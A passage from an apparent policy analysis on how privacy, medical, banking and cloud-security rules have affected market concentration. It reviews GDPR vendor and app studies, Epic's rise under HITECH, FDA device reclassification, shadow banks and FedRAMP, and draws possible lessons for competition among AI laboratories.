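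Antitrust pressure makes it hard to tell what the FCC's access rules would have achieved alone. The Carterfone case began as an antitrust suit, and the registration rules took effect while AT&T was defending itself against a break-up, which gave it good reason not to obstruct competitors too openly. The FCC had also spent decades trying to make AT&T deal fairly with competitors, with limited success, before the divestiture changed which suppliers the local networks bought from.

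A rule that barred AI laboratories from selling medical products, or required them to sell model access to every medical software company on equal terms, would resemble the rules that divided the markets around AT&T. Ordinary medical approval, which does neither, is more like telephone equipment registration, because it applies to a product and any manufacturer can seek it. But a telephone maker only had to show that its product would not harm the network, which it could do with a bench test, while a medical company may have to show that its product works on patients, at a cost that could keep out many specialist companies.

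## Measured effects of privacy law on internet companies

The rules on AT&T changed gradually over seventy years, so the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is easier to study because companies in every industry had to comply from the same day, 25 May 2018. Researchers can count a website's suppliers, or the apps in an online store, just before and after that date.

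GDPR covers personal data, including the codes in cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a returning browser. A company needs a legal basis to use such data. Regulators generally require websites that share it with advertisers to get consent, so visitors must opt in and the site must list the companies receiving their data. Companies must also collect only the data they need, report breaches, and let people see, correct and delete their data. Before GDPR, the maximum fine for a privacy violation ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. GDPR raised it to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

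GDPR applies across industries, so studies of it can test whether compliance costs and legal risk favour large companies, but not whether separate rules for hospitals, banks and law firms divide a market. A vendor can reuse much of its GDPR compliance work for customers in all three industries. In the earlier formula for shared compliance work, σ is therefore close to 1, the best case for a general provider. Sector rules with less in common would probably give general providers a smaller cost advantage.

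### Website vendors in the first week

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host files. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors' servers as the page loads, so software can record which vendors a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors used by 27,303 sites, drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned the sites 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018, connecting through France so that each site would treat them as a European visitor.

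One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or by 15 percent. About three-quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. Sites cut advertising vendors the most, by 24 percent.

The sites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones. Johnson and colleagues defined a vendor's market share as its share of all the links between websites and vendors, and calculated the HHI from these shares:

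| Vendors | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | +17% |
| Advertising only | 348 | 436 | +25% |
| Likely to use personal data | 186 | 222 | +19% |
| Unlikely to use personal data | 487 | 515 | +6% |
| All except Google and Facebook | 46 | 43 | −6% |

The increase was therefore largest where GDPR mattered most, and it came entirely from Google and Facebook. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Both companies still lost customers. The share of sites using Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78 to 72 percent, but smaller vendors lost proportionally more.

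The HHI is only 171, even though Google has almost a third of the links, because the calculation treats Google Analytics, Google's advertising platform and its other tools as separate vendors. If Google were counted as one firm, its share alone would contribute 829 points before GDPR and 1,018 after. The percentage increase in HHI would be somewhat larger, and the market would be close to the level that American agencies call moderately concentrated.

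The study has no control group. American sites also had to comply if they targeted Europeans, and some changed their practices for everyone. However, vendor use had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the deadline, so a sudden fall of 15 percent is hard to explain without GDPR. This argument weakens over longer periods after the deadline, because other changes in the industry have more time to affect the figures.

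### The rebound and later enforcement

By early December 2018, the average site had as many vendors as before GDPR, and the HHI for all vendors was only 0.6 percent above its starting level. Advertising was the main exception among the large categories. Sites still used 6 percent fewer advertising vendors than in May, and the HHI for advertising was 6 percent higher.

Only a third of the links between sites and vendors that broke in the first week had returned by December. Most of the recovery came from sites adopting established vendors they had not used before, so small vendors recovered as a group, but many individual vendors did not get their old customers back.

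The 17 percent rise is therefore poor evidence that GDPR permanently entrenched Google and Facebook, although critics of regulation sometimes cite it without mentioning the rebound. The rebound does not prove that privacy law has no lasting effect either, since a law may affect a market only briefly if companies do not expect it to be enforced. Regulators fined nobody for breaking the cookie rules under GDPR in 2018, and many sites still contacted vendors before visitors had consented.

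Johnson and colleagues continued their scans and found that concentration rose again when pressure to comply returned. In the second half of 2020, many sites moved to a new industry system for recording consent, which required them to review their lists of vendors. Between August and October, vendor use fell by 7 percent and the HHI rose by 24 points, almost as much as in the first week of GDPR. The French regulator then gave sites until 1 April 2021 to start obtaining consent before loading cookies. Over the four weeks around that date, vendor use fell by a further 4 percent and the HHI rose by 11 points, with no sign of a reversal in the next two months.

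These later comparisons also lack control groups, and vendor use was already declining in 2020. But vendor use fell and concentration rose on three occasions when sites had a new reason to comply. The effect probably depends on continued enforcement.

### A larger sample with a smaller effect

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They used the year of data from before GDPR took effect to estimate the existing trend, then measured how far each group of sites departed from it. European sites with European audiences contacted 7.6 percent fewer outside domains immediately after the law took effect. Sites outside Europe with no European audience, which GDPR did not cover, contacted 2.2 percent fewer.

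They counted all of Google's services as one firm and found that the HHI rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7 percent. Google's overall share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7 percent, but the change differed between its markets:

| Google's market | Share before GDPR | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 |
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Content delivery | 70.6% | −0.4 |
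| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |

Google therefore gained share in the two markets that depend most on personal data and lost some in two markets it already dominated.

The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but their estimates differ tenfold, at 17 percent and 1.7 percent. Location is probably part of the reason. Peukert and colleagues used an archive that visits websites from California, and sites can use different vendors for American visitors. Three months after GDPR, Johnson and colleagues found that sites with mostly non-European audiences used 1.9 fewer vendors than before for a visitor from France and 1.7 more for a visitor from the United States. The smaller estimate therefore mainly measures how far GDPR's effect spread beyond the visitors it protects, and the larger one is a better guide to its effect in Europe.

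### Why websites kept the largest vendors

Johnson and colleagues looked at sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competing vendor before GDPR, and dropped one of them in the first week after the law took effect. These sites kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. In the same comparison for social media, sites kept Facebook 87 percent of the time. Keeping either company required extra work because neither had joined the industry's system for passing visitors' consent choices to vendors.

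Under GDPR, a website can share responsibility for what its vendors do with personal data, and visitors can sue the site for a vendor's violations. A site that cannot inspect every vendor's practices can reduce its risk by using fewer vendors. Peukert and colleagues suggest that such a site may also prefer a large vendor with the resources to deal with legal challenges.

Sites with a small European audience cut about twice as many vendors as those with a mainly European one, which supports the idea that fear of fines led sites to cut vendors. The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so two companies that each earn €1 billion worldwide both face a maximum of €40 million, even if one earns 5 percent of its revenue in Europe and the other 95 percent. That fine would equal 80 percent of the first company's annual European revenue, but only about 4 percent of the second's. Sites with no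 European visitors made smaller cuts than those with a few.

Legal risk is a better explanation for why sites cut vendors than for which ones they kept. Sites may have kept Google's advertising platform because it brought in the most money. Nobody observed the price or quality of the vendors' services, so the 98.9 percent figure combines a preference for legal safety with a preference for a better product.

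Consent was the mechanism in the earlier model of a generalist and a specialist, but it seems to have mattered little here. About 14 percent of the sites used a standard tool for privacy notices or consent, and the HHI rose by 25 points both among vendors to these sites and among vendors to the rest. This is not a full test of the model, because in 2018 websites chose the vendors and visitors had little say. Few sites showed visitors a list of vendors or waited for their answer before contacting the vendors.

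Large companies may also benefit when data becomes harder to share. Peukert and colleagues argue that GDPR made sharing data within a company less risky than sharing it between companies, because a company that shares data only internally has fewer outside partners whose mistakes could make it liable. This favours a firm like Google, which can share data among its own advertising, analytics and video services.

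### The fall in the number of apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps available at the end of 2017, and that number fell by about a third within a year. After GDPR took effect, 47 percent fewer new apps appeared per quarter than before.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3 percent of total usage. If the remaining apps kept their relative shares, the loss would have raised the store's HHI by only about 7 percent. Janßen and colleagues are more concerned about apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. The researchers estimate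 that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from the store by about 32 percent.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably removed many of the missing apps. It was clearing out old, copied and low-quality apps around that time, and its store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in March 2018, two months before GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar fall. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of Google's app revenue, so it would be surprising if GDPR had caused the loss of a third of all apps.

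The location of developers adds to the doubt about whether GDPR caused apps to disappear. In the year after GDPR, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38 and 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues infer that GDPR affected developers everywhere, but Google removing apps worldwide would produce the same pattern. Within a quarter, 30 percent of apps that asked for sensitive data disappeared, compared with 16 percent of other apps. GDPR could explain this difference, but so could Google's removal of apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

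The evidence on new apps is stronger because they also became about half as common in Apple's store, which Google's policies cannot explain. But the decline began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating GDPR or because the app market was maturing. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. GDPR therefore probably reduced the number of apps, but the estimates of a third fewer apps and a 32 percent loss to consumers attribute too much to it.

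### Investment, data costs and competition

*The Antitrust and Privacy Interface*, by Pinto, Sokol and Zhu, reviews several studies that compare companies of different sizes or in different places. In one of them, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used records of venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019 and found that, after GDPR, the monthly number of deals for data-reliant EU ventures fell by 31 percent relative to the United States. The comparison with the United States helps to rule out worldwide changes in investment as the cause. But investors might have moved money from European to American companies, which would make the fall in Europe look larger than it was.

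Mert Demirer and colleagues studied companies' use of cloud storage from 2016 to 2021. They estimated that GDPR raised the cost of storing data by 20 percent on average, by 25 percent for the smallest firms and by 13 percent for the largest. If a small firm and a large one had paid the same before GDPR, the small firm would now pay about 11 percent more. That gap is far smaller than in the R Street Institute's example of the start-up and the billion-dollar company, but it lasts as long as the firms keep storing data.

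The result also fits Trebbi and colleagues' view that exemptions reduce the burden on the smallest American firms, because GDPR has few exemptions for small companies.

Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver found a similar difference among online shops, where recorded revenue fell by 17 percent at smaller shops and 8 percent at larger ones. However, a shop's analytics software may miss purchases by customers who refuse tracking, and smaller shops had lower consent rates, so some of the gap may reflect missing data rather than lost sales.

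Privacy law can also weaken leading firms. Xi Wu and Min-Seok Pang compared Apple's lists of the most popular apps in the EU and the United States from 2015 to 2019. The number of newcomers among free apps rose by 14 percent in the European lists relative to the American ones, while the number among paid apps fell by 28 percent. They argue that the leading free apps had relied on large amounts of user data, and that GDPR reduced this advantage. Paid apps depended less on such data, so newcomers faced the compliance costs without the same benefit.

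Privacy law could affect competition in AI because general providers and specialists can both depend on data. A rule that limits what an AI laboratory can learn from its customers' records could help a specialist that already has its own records, while a rule that mainly restricts sharing between companies could favour the firm that already holds the most data.

### Rules that apply only to the largest platforms

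The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. In 2023 the Commission named Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, and their main duties began in March 2024.

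A gatekeeper needs users' consent to combine personal data from its services, which reduces the advantage that Peukert and colleagues describe. It must not rank its own products above competitors' in search results, and it must let users install other companies' app stores. The fixed cost of compliance falls on the leading firms, not on the start-ups competing with them. The thresholds are so high that few companies would limit their growth to stay below them.

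Competitors may not gain customers even if their costs fall. To comply with the Act, Google removed some direct links to Google Maps from its European search pages. People who want Google Maps may search for it by name, in which case other map services would gain little. A rule aimed at a leading firm may have little effect on its market share if customers already prefer its product and can still reach it easily.

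## Measured effects of medical and banking rules

Researchers have also studied American rules that, unlike GDPR, apply to a single sector: a subsidy for certified hospital software, the approval of medical devices, and tighter bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Competition changed differently in each case.

### Paying hospitals to use certified records

An electronic health record system holds patients' notes and test results and lets staff order drugs and treatment. In 2008 only 9 percent of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States had even a basic one, according to official statistics (*Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, 2026). The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors extra payments for using a certified system in specified ways. Payments began in 2011,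 and penalties for not complying began in 2015. By 2014, 99 percent of hospitals had a certified system. The subsidies had cost $30 billion by 2017 (Batt and Appelbaum, *Financialization through Health IT, Part I*, 2025).

A vendor could still sell an uncertified system, but its customers would not receive the payments. Certification therefore mattered almost as much as a licence, although it was fairly easy to get. *Evolving Vendor Market for HITECH-Certified Ambulatory EHR Products* (Gold, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with ten vendors of systems for doctors' practices, who agreed that the first stage of requirements was easy to meet.

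Early evidence pointed to more competition. Vest, Yoon and Bossak (2013), in *Changes to the electronic health records market*, followed 3,447 hospitals from 2006 to 2010 and calculated an HHI for each hospital referral region, an area within which patients usually travel for specialist care. The number of vendors rose and local markets became more competitive, mostly among small hospitals, with little change among large ones. However, the data end before the first payments, so they reflect only market changes as hospitals and vendors prepared for the payments, along with any trends that began before the Act.

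Studies of doctors' practices cover the first payments. *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* (2014) uses data from Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions and employed three of the five authors. The number of EHR vendors with active users on the network rose from 96 in early 2009 to 229 in early 2012. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell from 1,022 to 876 over the same period, but it had been only 814 a year earlier. The ten largest vendors' share rose from 72.4 percent in 2008 to 77.5 percent in 2012. Gold and colleagues counted 353 vendors whose customers had qualified for payments by October 2012, and 16 of them had three-quarters of the market. Many vendors entered, but most of them had very few customers.

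### Epic's growing share of hospitals

A. Jay Holmgren and Nate Apathy found that the hospital market became more concentrated between 2012 and 2021. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) puts the national HHI at 1,452 in 2012 and above 2,500 in 2018. This is compatible with the result for 2006 to 2010, since hospitals could have tried new vendors while giving up paper and later replaced them with a market leader.

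Epic Systems, which has sold health software since 1979, gained the most. At the end of 2025 it supplied 43.7 percent of acute care hospitals, with 56.9 percent of the beds, according to figures from the research firm KLAS in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Three years earlier it had about 36 percent of hospitals and 48 percent of beds.

Based on their shares of hospitals, the three largest vendors contributed about 2,190 points to the HHI in 2022 and 2,605 in 2025. The 2018 HHI of over 2,500 therefore probably gives large hospitals more weight, for instance by counting beds. Based on beds, Epic alone contributed 3,238 points in 2025.

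Epic is a domain specialist. Cerner, the second-largest vendor, was also a specialist until June 2022, when Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing to every industry, bought it for $28.3 billion. Oracle's share of hospitals has since fallen from about 25 percent to 21.9 percent. In 2025 it lost a net 56 hospitals, and most of the small hospital groups that left went to Epic. A general technology company thus lost customers to a specialist even though it had bought a certified product already in use for thousands of hospital beds. Customers complained to KLAS about layoffs and changes of direction at Oracle, so poor management may explain the losses better than regulation does.

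### Certification and the other causes of consolidation

If the fixed cost of certification caused the consolidation, small vendors should have left the market, and many did. Batt and Appelbaum report that KLAS counted more than 1,000 vendors of health records in 2009 and roughly 400 in 2019. The certification requirements became more demanding in 2014.

The smallest vendors of hospital electronic health records had too few customers for their departure to explain much of the rise in market concentration. In June 2014, 169 vendors supplied certified products to 4,483 hospitals, according to the federal data in *Hospital EHR Vendors*. Forty-five of them supplied the main system to fewer than ten hospitals each, including 30 that supplied only one. Together these 45 vendors served at most 165 hospitals as main supplier, or under 4 percent of the total. If all 45 had closed and the others had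 kept their relative shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, would have risen by about 8 percent. It actually rose by more than 70 percent between 2012 and 2018.

Abulibdeh and colleagues blame weak certification. The tests did not measure how well a system worked in practice, so poor products qualified. Hospitals that had bought them later switched to better ones such as Epic's. Batt and Appelbaum put more weight on the deadline. Hospitals had to buy quickly to collect the subsidy, which favoured established vendors, and the money went to buyers of existing systems rather than to start-ups. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on compliance being expensive.

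Hospital mergers also helped Epic. The American Medical Association found that hospital markets became more concentrated on average between 2013 and 2021, and that 78 percent of hospitals belonged to a larger system. A group that buys a hospital often moves it to the group's own software. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic added 83 hospitals in 12 months* (2023), many hospitals that had recently switched from Cerner to Epic did so after such a purchase. An industry analyst cited by Batt and Appelbaum attributed 15 percent of Epic's gains in 2022 to mergers. At that rate, mergers would account for about 12 of the 83 hospitals, leaving most of the growth unexplained.

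Network effects probably account for more. Hospitals that use the same vendor can exchange records more easily, so each new customer makes Epic more useful to the hospitals nearby. Freedman, Lin and Prince (2018), in *Does Competition Lead to Agglomeration or Dispersion in EMR Vendor Decisions?*, found that hospitals in the same area tended to choose the same vendor, especially where they competed harder for patients. *Costs of Technological Frictions* examines pairs of hospitals before and after one of them changed vendor. Once both used the same vendor, they sent each other 8 percent more inpatient transfers and 9 to 10 percent more referrals. Readmissions among the patients they shared fell by 11 percent, so patients benefited too.

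These network effects resemble those of the early telephone companies. The HITECH Act was supposed to make records systems exchange data, but it set no penalty for systems that could not. In 2015 federal officials reported to Congress that vendors were charging high fees for connections and using formats that locked customers in. Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and detailed rules on data exchange followed in 2020. By then nearly every hospital had chosen a system, and replacing one may cost a large hospital group hundreds of millions of dollars. Epic has continued to gain market share under the new rules.

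Epic may also have the better product. Hospital executives told KLAS that they chose Epic for its platform and support as well as for data exchange, and Oracle's system had the lowest ratings in KLAS's 2026 rankings. Abulibdeh and colleagues reply that Epic's projects in Norway, Denmark, Finland and the United Kingdom ran into serious trouble, so its success at home may owe more to the structure of the American market. Quality and lock-in are hard to separate. In the KLAS survey, 35 percent of the Oracle customers sampled said they might leave or wanted to but couldn't.

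HITECH applied to the whole country at once, and the main vendors sold nationally, so researchers have no comparison group to show how the market would have developed without certification. Nearly all hospitals had certified systems by 2014, yet Epic was still taking customers from its competitors in 2025. This timing suggests that the subsidy probably brought forward a consolidation that network effects and differences in quality would have caused anyway, and that the cost of certification played a small part.

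### The three classes of medical device

Medical device approval restricts sales more directly. Since 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted devices into three classes by risk. The costs below are averages from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies.

| Class | Usual requirement | FDA-related cost per device |
|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Register the factory | Not estimated |
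| II, moderate risk | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, a process called 510(k) clearance | $24 million |
| III, high risk | Obtain premarket approval, usually with evidence from clinical trials | $75 million |

A device unlike anything already on sale starts in Class III unless its maker persuades the FDA to put it in a lower class. The FDA can later move a whole type of device to a lower class, once doctors have used it long enough to reveal its risks. In 1994, for example, it moved daily-wear soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II.

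The entry model illustrates how much such a move might matter. A market with just enough demand for three firms when each firm's only fixed cost is $75 million would support six if that cost were $24 million.

### What happened when devices moved down a class

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not. Companies sometimes petition for a change when they have a new product ready, which would make the change look more effective than it was. For moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers therefore used only the 12 that the FDA began itself. Firms found these hard to predict, and innovation in the two groups had followed similar trends over the previous decade.

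After device types moved from Class III to Class II, the number of firms submitting their first ever device to the FDA rose by 600 percent, from a very low base of 0.1 firms a year for each device type to about 0.7. Existing device companies also entered the reclassified markets about five times as often. Patent filings more than doubled, and later patents cited the new ones more often.

Most of the newcomers seem to have been independent. Rogers looked up 20 new spinal-implant makers that submitted devices after a 2008 reclassification. One was a subsidiary of a larger company, and larger companies bought only two of the others over the next 13 years.

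But established firms supplied most of the new products. *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, by the Brookings Institution economist Matthew Fiedler, summarises an earlier draft of the study, in which a move to Class II added 2.3 new devices a year to an average of 0.5. Only about 30 percent of the new devices came from new entrants. A large percentage increase in the number of new firms can therefore leave the leaders with most of the market. The study shows how approval affects entry, but Rogers did not measure market shares or the HHI, so the effect on concentration remains uncertain.

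Moving a device from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 percent, while entry by existing companies did not change significantly. The estimated fall in the price of outpatient procedures that use the devices was 32 percent when Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures, and about 13 percent when human coders did the matching. Prices did not change noticeably after moves from Class III to Class II.

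After devices moved down to Class I, the most lightly regulated class, reported hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61 to 71 percent. Rogers argues that FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection in court, and that losing it gave them a stronger reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit. Hospitalisations may have risen after devices moved down to Class II, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

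The study also shows that approval costs had held back inexperienced and small firms in particular. Rogers measured each firm's experience by the total time it had spent waiting for FDA decisions. After a move to Class II, the least experienced quarter of firms submitted about 850 percent more new devices, and the most experienced quarter about 50 percent more. Some of this gap arises because the inexperienced firms had submitted so few devices before. The smallest firms by assets also had the largest increases in patents. In Rogers's view, firms learn to deal with the FDA through experience, and this knowledge does not spread easily to other firms. An experienced company can reuse it for each new product, the same advantage that shared compliance work gave in the earlier example of three sectors.

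All these estimates come from devices that the FDA considered safe enough for lighter rules, and most had been on sale for decades. Rogers estimates that moves from Class III to Class II reduced the share of serious incidents only for device types more than about 30 years old. The results are therefore weak evidence for relaxing the rules on a new kind of AI diagnostic program. They are better evidence that approval requirements discourage firms without regulatory experience, although removing a requirement may not have exactly the opposite effect of introducing it.

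### The delay for the first firm in a category

Approval can also favour firms that wait for another firm to go first. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the pioneer in a new category of high-risk device spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in approval than the next firm. This implies that the pioneer waited about 28 months and the second firm about 21. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that regulators treated pioneers more favourably.

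Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* summarizes research on FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. Approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty over what evidence the FDA would want. The first firm has to settle this with the FDA, and the next can follow its example. The summary reports that small developers are less likely to go first and that earlier guidance from the FDA could reduce the uncertainty.

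Stern compared firms that all needed approval, so the 7.2 months measures only the extra burden on a pioneer, not the burden all the firms shared. Pioneering devices may also differ from later ones in ways that lengthen the review. The effect on market structure is uncertain. A large company can better withstand the delay and may have the new category to itself for a while, but by going first it also makes entry easier for the firms that follow.

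### Bank rules and non-bank lenders

In the American mortgage market, stricter rules covered only some competitors. Banks take deposits and in return must accept regular inspections and limits on their lending. Shadow banks lend without taking deposits, so most of these rules do not apply to them. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*. Fintech lenders such as Quicken Loans, which handle applications online, grew fastest.

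Capital requirements, one of the rules that became stricter, make a bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, which is more expensive than deposits. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 10 percent, depositors accept 2 percent, and a regulator raises the requirement from $4 to $5 for every $100 of mortgages. The extra dollar of shareholders' money costs the bank 8 cents more a year than a dollar of deposits, so its mortgages become 0.08 percentage points more expensive to fund. A shadow bank that sells its mortgages soon after making them avoids this cost.

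Buchak and colleagues studied four changes that increased the burden on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past mortgage lending, and the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which moved some lenders to a different supervisor. Each change affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there. They found that banks reduced their lending more where the new constraints were tighter, and that shadow banks replaced part of the lost lending.

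The local comparisons show that regulation moved business away from banks, but they can't show how much of shadow banks' national growth it caused. To estimate that, the researchers built a model of the mortgage market in which lenders differ in regulation, technology and funding costs. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60 percent of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30 percent. These percentages are approximate and depend on the model's assumptions. In an earlier draft they were 55 and 35, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*.

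Technology helped lenders avoid regulation, but it also apparently made their service convenient enough that customers would pay more for it. Fintech lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, or roughly $450 a year on a $300,000 loan.

The shift also had limits. Fintech lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee standard mortgages. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) later found that shadow banks replaced banks mainly in loans that are easy to sell. Banks kept the loans that a lender has to hold itself. Firms outside a rule can take over a regulated activity only if they can do it without the advantages of being regulated, such as deposits.

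### Why the effects differ

The effects differ largely because the rules applied to different firms. Every maker of a device type faced the same approval process, so easing it let in firms that had been unable to afford the earlier process. Bank rules raised costs for one group of lenders but not for their competitors, and customers moved to the competitors as a result. Certification applied to all vendors but cost them relatively little, and it came with a subsidy that led every hospital to buy a system within a few years. The Rogers and Buchak studies have comparison groups and support conclusions about cause. The history of health records shows only that certification and consolidation happened together.

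The mortgage case suggests how general AI providers could gain from sector rules that do not apply to them. If a medical rule covers diagnostic software but not a general chatbot that answers the same questions, some users may move to the chatbot, as borrowers moved to shadow banks. Hospitals could not easily switch if their insurers or regulators required an approved product.

Where a rule does cover the laboratories, the device evidence is harder to apply, because firm size and FDA experience were unrelated in Rogers's data. A frontier laboratory can afford the fixed cost that keeps start-ups out, but it has little experience with medical approval, so an established device maker may still get its products approved faster. The laboratory could hire experienced people or buy a company that has them. Oracle gained both experience and customers when it bought Cerner, but it has been losing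 those customers to Epic since then.

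## Cloud computing under security and privacy rules

Cloud companies are the closest parallel to AI laboratories among general-purpose providers that already work under sector rules. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent similar computing services to hospitals, banks and government agencies, and smaller firms build products on those services. When a cloud company gets a security approval, firms that build on its service can reuse part of that approval, whereas a medical device maker seeks approval only for its own product.

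### How FedRAMP works

The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to check the security of cloud services for federal agencies, which had until then each done their own checks. A service has a low, moderate or high impact level, depending on whether a security failure would do limited, serious or catastrophic harm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the usual route to approval in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024):

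1. The company finds an agency willing to sponsor its service.
2. It hires an accredited outside assessor, which tests the service and reports the results.
3. The sponsoring agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to accept the risk.
4. FedRAMP's staff review the file and list the service as authorised.
5. Other agencies can rely on the same evidence when they decide whether to use the service.

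When agencies reuse each other's authorisations, the federal government becomes more like a single market, much as states did for electric companies when state commissions replaced town regulators. In April 2023 the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorisations and FedRAMP had approved 300 services, or about five authorisations per service on average.

Sponsorship works against newcomers, however. The sponsor pays for the review, while every later agency benefits from it, so each agency has a reason to wait for another to go first, and some sponsor nothing. A company that already sells to the government can ask an existing customer to sponsor it, but a newcomer has to persuade an agency to spend money on a product it may never have used.

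Agencies do not always follow the rule. Nine told the White House budget office that they were using unauthorised cloud services in late 2022. The Department of Veterans Affairs has also clarified that a company can win a cloud contract without already having FedRAMP approval (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

### The cost of approval and the wait

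GAO asked 13 cloud companies what approval had cost them between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled $12.4 million, or about $1.55 million per company. Agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service ranged from $12,000 to $706,000.

These figures are rough, because few organisations had tracked their actual costs and they counted different things. One company's estimate of $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business's estimate of $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. The estimates are therefore too inconsistent to establish whether small companies pay more or less than large ones, but they show that a small company can face a bill in the millions. A company that keeps 20 cents of every dollar of government sales before compliance costs would need $15 million in government sales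 to recover $3 million.

Approval was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024. Final authorisation was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and a company that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. Only a little over 350 services had completed it in 13 years. FedRAMP did not break these times down by company size, but even an equal wait is harder on a start-up that depends on investors' money than on a company with plenty of other customers.

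FedRAMP also acknowledged that its requirements had in effect forced companies to build separate government versions of their products, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. A separate version adds another fixed cost, but it also means that a provider that serves many sectors can reuse less of its compliance work across them.

### Control inheritance

A small software firm can avoid some of these costs by building on a cloud that already has approval. FedRAMP's moderate level has 323 controls, or security requirements, under the older process. The firm inherits a control when it relies on the cloud company's evidence for it instead of producing its own. Suppose it sells appointment software to veterans' hospitals and runs the software on AWS:

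| Requirement | Who has to show that the product meets it |
|---|---|
| Locks, guards and fire protection at the data centre | AWS, and the firm inherits the control |
| Encryption of stored data | Both: AWS supplies the encryption, and the firm turns it on and controls the keys |
| Secure code in the appointment software | The firm |
| Security training for the firm's own staff | The firm |

How many security controls a firm can inherit from its cloud provider depends on what it rents. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a customer renting basic servers manages the operating system and applications itself, whereas a cloud platform includes the operating system. A firm that rents a platform therefore has less to secure and less compliance to demonstrate.

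With made-up figures, suppose approval would cost the firm $4 million if it ran its own data centre and $1.5 million on AWS. If it keeps 20 cents per dollar of sales, inheritance reduces the government sales it needs to break even from $20 million to $7.5 million, so many more specialists could enter.

Inheritance also ties the firm to AWS. If it moved to Azure, it would have to replace AWS's evidence with Microsoft's and pay an assessor to test the changed system. If this costs $600,000 and the firm plans three years ahead, AWS could charge it up to $200,000 a year more than Azure before moving would save the firm money. Writing software that runs on any cloud makes the technical move easier, but the firm still has to update its approval.

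Control inheritance thus lets a specialist buy the common part of its compliance work from a supplier. The likely result is many specialists that depend on a few cloud companies.

### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

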